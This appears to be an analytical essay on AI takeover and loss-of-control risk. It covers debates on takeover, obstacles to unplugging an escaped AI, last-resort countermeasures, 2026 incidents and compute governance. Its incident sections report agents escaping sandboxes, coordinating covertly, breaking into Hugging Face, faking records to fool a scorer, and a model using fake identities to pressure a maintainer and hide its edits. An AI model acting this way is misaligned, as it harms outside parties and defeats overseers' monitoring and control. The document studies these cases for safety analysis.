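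Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares the AI systems to a population on the verge of revolution. Most people avoid attacking the government while they expect to lose, but fighting can break out quickly once they see a chance to win together. He also doubts that having many AI companies would keep a balance of power if all their systems were willing to join together against people.

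Keeping the number of AI systems small would not necessarily help, because the world would then be full of computers that could run more of them. The researcher Carl Shulman calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped system could break into some of those computers, copy itself, earn money and recruit people to rent more computers.

Three hundred million remote workers could do a lot, but they could not do physical jobs such as repairing an electrical transformer. To get around this, Karnofsky supposes that people have already given AI systems control of many robots, vehicles and weapons because it was profitable. In that case, people would have handed over much of the power needed for a takeover before any fighting started. His argument also depends much less than it first appears to on harm being easier than protection. AI systems with more workers and resources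 than people have could win even if defense were easier than attack.

### Grace's objections

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubts that capable AI systems would gain control so easily. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that people get their power from knowledge, tools and institutions that billions of people have built up, not from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an ordinary American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Grace therefore argues that we should not expect an AI system somewhat smarter than a person to accomplish what a whole society can. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest mathematicians of the century, working on it.

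AI systems might also lack the social advantages that turn intelligence into power. They generally do not own property, vote or receive wages, so the profits from their work go to their owners. People may refuse to give them important jobs because nobody can verify their goals. They will also compete with people who have AI tools, which narrows the gap in ability. Grace notes that very intelligent people earn somewhat more than average but do not run the world.

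Another of her objections is that taking over the universe would help a little with almost any goal, even finding romance, but would take so much effort that it is a ridiculous way to pursue one. Most AI systems might likewise do better by pursuing their goals within the law. This depends on how much effort a takeover would take, and premise 1 reduces the effort needed to destroy human resistance but not the effort needed to run what is left.

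Finally, Grace applies the standard argument for AI catastrophe to corporations. They also have goals that differ from what people want, seek power, and can do things no individual can. They cause problems but have not destroyed humanity. One reply is that corporations are made of people, who can refuse orders or report crimes. Grace accepts that such a difference might matter, but says it must then be included in the argument about AI. Replacing employees with AI systems and robots would remove this protection, because nobody would be left to refuse.

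Grace and Karnofsky disagree less than they seem to. Grace is mainly describing a small number of AI systems, and she agrees that AI systems with the combined abilities of a million human civilizations could probably take over. She says that what matters is how much thinking AI systems do and how much of it serves their own aims. Karnofsky estimates the amount of thinking and assumes that all of it goes toward a takeover. His 300 million copies would have no loyal colleagues to hide from if they all had the same hidden aim, but if only one in 1,000 were hostile, those 300,000 conspirators would have to hide from about 1,000 times as many loyal copies.

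Grace and Karnofsky also make different guesses about whether people will trust AI systems with property and authority. Grace's systems stay weak because people don't trust them, while Karnofsky's gain power because companies can make money by trusting them. Commercial pressure makes Karnofsky's guess more likely for ordinary work. It is easier to imagine governments holding back on weapons and power grids, where a mistake would do much more harm. Grace concluded that AI is reasonable to worry about, but saw no good reason to consider disaster overwhelmingly likely.

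### Could people switch off an AI that had escaped?

A program stops when its computer loses power, so the most common reply to all of this is that people could pull the plug. Bengio answers with a list of obstacles that he takes from Oliver Sourbut:

- **Speed:** an AI system might gain power before anyone could react.
- **Concealment:** people might not notice that it was gaining power.
- **Redundancy:** software is easy to copy, so switching off one computer may leave many others running.
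- **Self-copying:** the AI might make new copies by itself. A computer virus or a pathogen that it released would also keep spreading after the AI was gone.
- **Dependence:** people who relied on the AI's services might resist turning it off.

In *Un-unpluggability*, Sourbut explains that these properties come in degrees, and that an AI system with enough of any of them could be very hard to unplug. He also asks who would decide whether to unplug it. One company might want to shut down a model that another company or a government was still using.

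Even an AI that has not escaped can be hard to turn off completely. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* uses the old model GPT-4 as an example. OpenAI offered it through several services in many data centers, Microsoft ran its own versions, and both companies probably had experimental copies that nobody had fully cataloged. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that companies also have a financial reason to delay, since they would lose revenue by turning off their AI.

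Copies that spread by themselves are the hardest case, but people would not have to find every copy at once. Suppose each search removes a fraction r of the copies, and the number of remaining copies grows by a factor of g before the next search. The total shrinks if

g × (1 − r) < 1

If the copies multiply tenfold between searches, each search has to remove more than 90% of them for the total to shrink. Removing 95% would halve the total each time, and 1,000 copies would shrink to about one after ten rounds. This assumes that the searches stay equally effective. An AI system that learned from each search how to hide better would lower the share removed, and one that stored inactive copies offline could return years later.

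Defenders also benefit from the size of advanced AI models. A large model cannot run well on an ordinary home computer. It needs specialized chips, which are expensive and use a lot of electricity. Most of these chips are in data centers whose owners can check what their customers are doing. A smaller model could run undetected in more places but would usually be less capable.

AI companies are preparing for this problem by testing layers of defenses that detect suspicious behavior, stop the agents responsible and shut down the resources they are using, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI aims to fully automate its shutdown procedures for severe problems. It overhauled its response system after some of its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents had gone unchecked on the internet for four days, according to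 Rep. Lieu's office's *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026). Automatic shutdown helps mainly by making the response faster. It could do little about an attack that looked like normal use, and false alarms would seriously disrupt hospitals or banks that relied on the model.

Bengio and colleagues judged in early 2026 that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported that AI would first have to become much better at carrying out long plans by itself, hiding its actions, escaping supervision, getting into systems that matter in the physical world and stopping people from turning it off. None of these abilities would keep a power station running, though all five would make an AI system harder to switch off.

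### Last resorts against a rogue AI

People might face an AI system that had already spread around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do by itself, quickly and with worldwide effect. He assumes the AI poses an imminent, catastrophic threat and can keep working without human maintenance. He examines three options and finds none reliable.

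The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, which would produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would strongly affect only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Ordinary buildings would protect much of the equipment inside, and a windowless metal-sided building would weaken the pulse about tenfold. The pulses might wreck power grids that people need to survive. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

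The second option is to shut down the internet, so that the AI could not spread or coordinate its copies. The internet has no central switch, but governments could try to disrupt the systems that direct its traffic, or physically disconnect major cables and exchange points. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables and many private and satellite links, and organizations in different countries would have to cooperate. A capable AI system might find routes that remained open. The shutdown would also disrupt banking, emergency services and industry. At best, it would contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt down the copies without using the internet.

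The third option is to send other software after the AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would find it and delete it. These programs would do less damage to society than the other options, but they might also get out of control. A kill switch would make them safer for people but would give the rogue AI a weakness to exploit. The hunters would have an advantage because people could openly give them whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. Vermeer thinks this option is relatively more likely to work, but calls it highly speculative.

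He suggests combining the options and, above all, planning with other countries in advance and preventing such a crisis. He deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centers, as well as attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

Those omissions matter because assuming that the AI can work without people rules out many of the less drastic responses. If the AI still needed human workers, they could stop delivering fuel or refuse to replace broken parts, and a government could cut off electricity to one region at a time. These measures would cause hardship but would be far less destructive than nuclear explosions. They would also give people time to find the AI's remaining copies.

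Vermeer says that using electromagnetic pulses against an AI would make sense only if they hurt the AI's plans more than humanity's efforts to survive. The same test applies to any fight over shared infrastructure, because the side that needs it less loses less by destroying it. At present AI systems need the grid at least as much as people do. An AI system with protected factories, its own power supply and robots to maintain them would need the public grid much less, and could then threaten people with a blackout that would hurt them more.

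### Catastrophe, coercion or lasting rule?

The asymmetry between harm and protection best supports the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. An attacker who wants only to destroy doesn't need supplies for afterwards or anyone's obedience. The attack could kill millions of people, or conceivably cause human extinction, without putting any AI system in charge. It could also leave AI systems running outside anyone's control for a few weeks or months until their power failed, which might be a loss of control but would not be a lasting takeover.

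The asymmetry gives weaker support to the idea that AI could take control through coercion. A well-hidden AI system that made believable threats to use a weapon might get money, computing power or a promise that nobody would try to shut it down. People could live under such threats for years, as they have lived with nuclear weapons. But the threats would give the system a veto over some decisions, which is much less than the power to run a country, and its position would weaken if people found the weapon or learned to defend against it.

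The power to do harm would help an AI system least in achieving lasting rule, and an early attack would make such rule harder to achieve. The most plausible route to lasting rule is for people to automate the economy first, which they would do for profit whether or not harm was easier than protection. The ease of doing harm would matter only at the end, when an AI system no longer needed people and could remove those who resisted.

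As long as people do most of the physical work, the chance that a catastrophe would leave AI in control is therefore probably well below one half. That chance would rise as machines learned to run mines, power stations and chip factories without people, even if AI became no better at causing harm.

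## What do the loss-of-control incidents of 2026 show?

No AI system has yet ruled over anyone, but in the summer of 2026 AI agents attacked real companies and people without being told to. The two best-documented cases both happened during security tests, and neither came close to a takeover. They are strong evidence that some AI systems will do unauthorized harm to finish a task, but weaker evidence that people could not stop it.

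### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret code, or "flag". It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone without internet access. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, and there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was written by two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one of the safety organization Redwood Research. They found that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and that one agent worked out how to leave messages for others in a shared service for downloading software. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 of those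 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The agents were trying to pass the test, and within hours they had found a way to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read that an automated scorer would also check how each agent got its flag, so they tried to fool the scorer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

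According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and was not running the programs that normally monitor agents' written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The agents were in a sandbox but escaped through previously unknown flaws.

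OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On July 4, heavy use by agents caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not know what the message board meant. The repairs happened to erase the board, and OpenAI resumed its tests. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that within two days of the repairs, agents had built a new board by a different method.

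Most of the attackers stopped on July 12, probably because an unrelated process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day and announced the intrusion on July 16, when it still did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's alarm did not go off until July 19, 11 days after the agents regained internet access. By then, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

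The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, stole passwords and keys, and obtained some private data. A few of them copied private test data into a public dataset. They also attacked one other outside service, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI says the events did not affect its own customers' data. This would be a serious crime if people had done it, but the damage was small compared with WannaCry or the Equifax breach.

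Some details are uncertain because the investigators had only six days and more text than they could read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze the records. They didn't catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute's incident began with a similar test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* reports that the institute ran a challenge 122 times with seven models, asking agents to do things such as find protected data in a simulated network. To measure what the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's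 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then used the accounts of several invented people to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

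The maintainer refused the code. On July 28, three days after the unauthorized activity began, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from and stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant. It had not set up live monitoring for the test, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, though it misbehaved in other runs without that mistake.

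Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", so it may have believed they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this possibility for the institute by replaying the incident in a simulation. They restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code, and edited its notes to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Once its notes contained about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run.

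When the notes also included a section that said not to attack, the model continued in only three of 25 runs. So a direct prohibition worked much better than facts from which the model should have inferred that it shouldn't attack. But a 12% failure rate is far too high for an agent with internet access.

When Mythos 5 claimed that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often bad. For instance, it argued that the setting must be artificial because the clocks showed the year 2026, which was the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such errors, so lack of ability is not a good explanation. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favored conclusions that helped a model finish its task, but they lacked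 the details of Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

Such reasoning could also mislead the programs that watch for misconduct. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's actions in another incident because the model's reasoning made them seem justified.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes that incident and three others. In all four, a testing partner told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access but had connected it to the internet by mistake, and Claude got into other organizations' systems. Meta and Google have also reported incidents. At least one case happened outside testing. According to Anthropic, an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to make him change his mind.

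### Bad alignment or bad security?

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a disagreement about what went wrong in these incidents. Many AI safety researchers blame a failure of alignment and expect worse incidents as agents become more capable and learn to hide their reasoning, while many security practitioners blame companies for neglecting basic precautions. For example, Andrew Chipman of the security firm ProCircular says in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test* that the test environment should have been physically separate from the public internet.

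The security camp is right that known precautions would have made a large difference. OpenAI found afterwards that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. But a large reduction per agent may not be enough when there are so many agents, since a single agent started the message board that hundreds of others joined. If 20,000 agents each had a 1% chance of starting a similar scheme, about 200 would do so. Cutting that chance a hundredfold would still leave an average of two, and an 86% chance of at least one.

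Poor security also explains only how the agents were able to attack, not why they tried. The British incident is the clearest evidence of an alignment failure, because Mythos 5 already had permission to use the internet and used it to deceive someone. At OpenAI, one of the training runs behind the main model had increasingly rewarded elaborate cheating, such as searching for hidden files, which may have taught the model to behave the same way in the test.

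The evidence that the problem gets worse with capability is mixed. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
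| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

OpenAI's newer models did this more often than its older ones. The rate for Anthropic's models rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and then fell almost to zero, though the later models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. GPT-6 Astra usually said the results it was seeing were fake, so its 32% rate may not reflect what it would do in a real network.

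The models' reasons for stopping are more worrying than the rates. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 stopped short of completing an attack mainly because they ran into practical obstacles or expected to. The other models mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore weak evidence of how a more skillful model with the same attitude would behave.

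Kapoor and Narayanan are known for the view that AI is a "normal technology", which will change society gradually, as electricity did, and which people can keep under control. They think these incidents are mainly a security problem and that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they disagree with practitioners who think known methods are enough. They think controlling agents that may misbehave is an unsolved problem, and that extra spending on it would probably help more than the same spending on alignment.

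They also reject the idea that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They argue that the danger depends on which specific harms it can do, so people should develop defenses against each one, starting with cyberattacks, because agents can carry those out by themselves. The incidents support this view for present systems, since hundreds of rogue agents were active for days without causing a disaster. The approach is less convincing for a much more capable agent, which could look for a harm that people had forgotten to defend against.

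Kapoor and Narayanan also admit mistakes in their essay. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while developers are still building and testing a model. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a particular field such as hacking, because they gave too little weight to how uneven its abilities are. The first admission damages their position most, because better methods will not help much by themselves if companies do not use the ones that already exist. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and to meet standards for how they are run.

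### How the incidents bear on the four premises

These incidents support premise 2, that some person or AI system will try to cause grave harm, more than they support the other premises, though only for small-scale harm. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". One hesitated to attack an outside company, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

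None of these agents was trying to hurt people for the sake of it, or showed any sign of a plan against humanity. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse. An agent that breaks into a company to pass a test might still refuse to help with a weapon. But Mythos 5 kept going when the evidence showed it was harming someone, and an agent that does this could do grave harm if its task seemed to require it.

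The incidents support premise 1, that AI makes some grave harms easier to cause than to prevent or repair, only for break-ins. Without human help, AI agents found new flaws in the systems of two technically skilled companies. But nothing they did was grave or irreversible, and Hugging Face ended their access within days by canceling the stolen credentials. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis to understand the attack, but that was not the cost of preventing it. In the British case, several days of work by an advanced AI system failed because the maintainer said no.

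Premise 3 is that defenders cannot make up the difference, but in these incidents they mostly failed to use the protections they had. They left monitors switched off and did not pass on warnings. The exception was in early July, when OpenAI's security team made a repair that new agents got around almost at once.

This incident also counts against LeCun's hope that good AI systems will stop bad ones. Over 90% of the 533 agents using the board while the attack was growing joined it. A few refused, and some took destructive action to stop others from copying private data, but OpenAI's account mentions none that warned a person. However, the agents on the board were mostly ones that had already looked for a way to cheat, and tens of thousands of others never took part, so the figure does not mean that nine in ten copies of the model were hostile.

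Karnofsky's argument assumed that copies of an AI system would work together against people, and the incident makes his case more plausible on this point. Within a few days, the agents had formed an organization that nobody had designed. They assigned each other tasks, and some ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments for the group. But they also got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests. OpenAI had trained some of its models to cooperate with other agents on shared tasks, and thinks this habit had spread to situations where it was not appropriate.

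The incidents give almost no support to premise 4, that control moves from people to AI. Administrator access let the agents control some computers but gave them no authority over anybody. The agents seem to have had little interest in keeping even this limited control. One that lost its access to Hugging Face guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. People regained control quickly once they noticed the problem, so neither case was a loss of control in the strict sense, in which people cannot readily get it back. OpenAI calls its incident a "warning shot", which seems about right.

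### Would people notice a more dangerous failure?

Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. Rogue agents became front-page news while they were still bad at hiding what they had done and far from causing serious harm. If that pattern continues, people will get many warnings before a disaster and can use them to improve their defenses.

Some of this has happened. OpenAI paused part of its training and now requires the kind of monitoring that was missing. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests, and it tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work.

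However, people can count only the failures they find. If nine agents misbehave clumsily and a tenth does so skillfully, investigators will see only the nine clumsy failures. Several of the 2026 incidents were hard to find even though the agents made little effort to hide. Anthropic did not discover one January incident until August, because its first search had left out the relevant records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is good evidence that there were few obvious incidents, but weaker evidence about subtle ones, because Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of the search had flagged.

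The OpenAI agents tried to falsify their records. At least 20% of those in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in doing so, and within five days some had found a way to make it look as if they had run a different command. About 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes, all of them small experiments as far as the investigators could tell. But the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. They didn't disguise their written reasoning, which set out their plans in plain language and is the source of most of what is known about their motives.

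The incident does not show that agents like these can't hide from people, because they hardly tried. An agent that expected people to read its reasoning might write less of it down, and monitoring is already becoming harder for other reasons. The British institute's alarm is a better model for the future because it responded to network traffic, which an agent has to send to attack another computer, whatever it writes down.

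Early failures are therefore moderately reassuring about the next few systems, which will probably include clumsy ones, but much less reassuring about a system that understands how people would catch it. They also help only if someone acts on them. OpenAI's first warning came when its own staff watched agents use the message board and reach the internet, but the company still took almost eight weeks to find out what the agents were doing.

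## Can governments and institutions make up for the attacker's advantage?

Governments are partly responsible for acting on warnings like those of 2026. They could probably offset much of the attacker's advantage, but at the end of 2026 few of the measures that would do so are binding.

Laws can reduce the danger even though they cannot make a vaccine quicker to test. They can keep the most capable AI away from most would-be attackers, give defenders more time before it spreads, or make the people who create the danger pay for it. In the earlier example, 1,000 attackers each had a 0.1% chance of success, which made the chance that at least one would succeed 63%. If only 50 of them could get the AI system they needed, that chance would fall to 5%, even though each attack would be just as hard to stop.

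Keeping AI away from attackers does not protect against a misaligned system inside a careful company. Addressing that danger requires rules about what developers may build and how they run it.

### Why governments can watch frontier training

Hardware is the easiest part of AI to control. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, which anyone can copy, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center that uses a lot of electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make this computing power, or "compute", a good target for rules. Inspectors can detect large facilities, sellers can withhold chips because they are physical objects, officials can measure how much compute someone has, and only a few companies can make the chips or the machines that print them.

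*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how governments could use these properties to restrain AI development. Governments would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute and move all sizable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers. They would track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes the limit easier to evade, and let rivals check that they were complying. People could keep using existing models.

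The limit has to apply before training because a finished model is much harder to control. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a company said it had deleted a dangerous model, nobody could reliably check that every copy was gone.

### What falling costs do to the limit

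Any fixed limit on compute becomes less effective over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test, which cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips did more computation per dollar and researchers found algorithms that needed less computation.

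In their model, the performance p that an investment of i dollars can buy is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, and the improvements multiply. The chips used for AI double in operations per dollar about every two years, and image classification needed half as many operations every nine months. Together these rates halve the cost about every six and a half months. A model that cost $100 million, which is roughly what GPT-4 reportedly cost, would then cost $1 million after three and a half years and $10,000 after about seven. Even this may be too slow for language models. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms alone reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

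Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of more efficient AI training. More people can afford a given ability each year, which is the access effect. The performance effect is that the biggest spenders can train models that nobody could train before. The biggest spenders will therefore usually be the first to encounter a new dangerous ability, so a government that supervises only them can still learn about it early.

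Having better AI than attackers helps defenders less if the ability in question has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so even the richest company no longer has a meaningfully better program. If the ability to design a deadly pathogen also had a ceiling, the leaders' advantage would shrink as more people gained that ability. Even without a ceiling, better AI might not be enough, because a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model designed.

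Developers may also no longer need a single large data center. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research showing that large training runs can now work with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, which would let scattered sites share the work. It warns that within a decade governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that if extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains, people with modest budgets may get close to the frontier.

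A limit on chips might also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines the limit, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Few attackers will train their own model if they can download one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first date on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a combined index.

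On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated four to seven months for models released by June, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so these figures do not show that the gap is widening again.

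A model that is half a year behind the leading models can still do damage. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users.

Developers of open-weight models differ in how much they do to prevent misuse. Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Moonshot, by contrast, deliberately reduced its model's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Someone with enough skill and compute might be able to train that ability back in, but reducing it at least makes misuse harder.

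All these gaps start from the closed model's public release. Its developer usually has the model for some time before then, so defenders with early access can get a longer head start than these gaps.

### Using the lag to prepare

A barrier that lasts three months will not stop a patient terrorist. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should treat the delay as an "adaptation buffer" like the one that safeguards can create.

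Toner's argument depends on the difference between tracking the most advanced AI systems and restricting a fixed ability. To know how close companies are to superintelligence, a government has to watch only the few most expensive systems at any time. Stopping people from getting AI's help to make smallpox is harder, because more people can afford a system with that ability every year. Toner asks readers to imagine that making a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

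The buffer begins when people can clearly predict a dangerous ability and ends when attackers can get it. Better testing makes it begin earlier, and delaying the release of open models makes it end later. Suppose open models match a closed model three months after it comes out. Defenders who learn about an ability on the day the closed model is released have three months to prepare, while defenders whose tests revealed it a year earlier have 15. Good forecasting could therefore add more time than restrictions do.

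Toner thought this period had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. Beginners gained little from AI in the 2025 laboratory trial, which suggests that her warning came early enough to be useful.

The time is valuable only if people use it to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that restricting access is brittle because it relies on a single barrier. One discovery that made training much cheaper could break that barrier, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, programs that search for software flaws have far outperformed people for years. Anyone could download them, but defenders used them too and often had the advantage because they had better access to the systems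 they were testing.

However, resilience requires work from many more people than restricting AI does. A president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order, but for resilience, hospitals, schools, power companies and DNA suppliers each have to spend money and change how they operate. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not good at organizing this kind of work, and think that is partly why restrictions look attractive.

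Toner does not extend her argument to AI takeover, because people have a lot of experience with criminals who get new tools and none with machines more capable than themselves. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) does include loss of control among the risks that societies could adapt to. Some protections against human attackers would also help against AI, since an air filter works equally well whether a person or an AI system released the virus. But the buffer depends on careful people having time to study an ability before attackers get it, and they would not have that time if the most advanced system were itself misaligned.

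### Can people build the protection first?

Buterin introduced defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). It covers four areas: physical resilience, such as local energy supplies; defense against disease; computer security; and tools that help people judge what is true. He prefers defenses that don't need an authority to decide who the good people are. Clean indoor air is a good example because it protects everyone in the building.

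The main objection is that few technologies are purely defensive. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) calls for a "digital immune system", AI that learns what normal activity looks like and reacts to deviations. It would be trained on attacks such as phishing emails and malicious DNA designs. But an attacker with a copy could use it to check which designs would escape notice.

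A technology that attackers can also use can still be worth accelerating if defenders gain more from it. Governments can influence who gains more by giving defenders access first. DNA companies could share a program for detecting dangerous orders with each other but not with their customers. Some protections, such as masks, ventilation and software with mathematical proofs of security, have very little offensive use.

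Paying for protection is a harder problem. A company that develops a better coding agent can sell it, but the owner of an office building who installs air filters pays the full price and gets only part of the benefit, because the filters also protect everyone the occupants would otherwise have infected. The market will therefore provide too little protection, so defensive acceleration needs public money or building codes like those that reduced the danger from fire.

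Protective technology might also arrive too late if superintelligence is only a few years away. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin suggested responding to that situation first with legal liability. If that was not enough, he proposed building the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies signed a permission every week. Each permission would cover every chip, so the three bodies could not switch off one country and spare another.

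### Would the threat of sabotage stop a race?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the attacker's advantage could deter states from racing to build superintelligence, because a large AI project is easier to sabotage than to protect. If one state aggressively tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals could disrupt the project with covert cyberattacks or, if necessary, bomb its data centers. Each state would know this and hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think it already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

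Despite the similar name, this threat differs from mutual assured destruction in its timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds. It must find the project, judge how close it is to succeeding and do enough damage in time.

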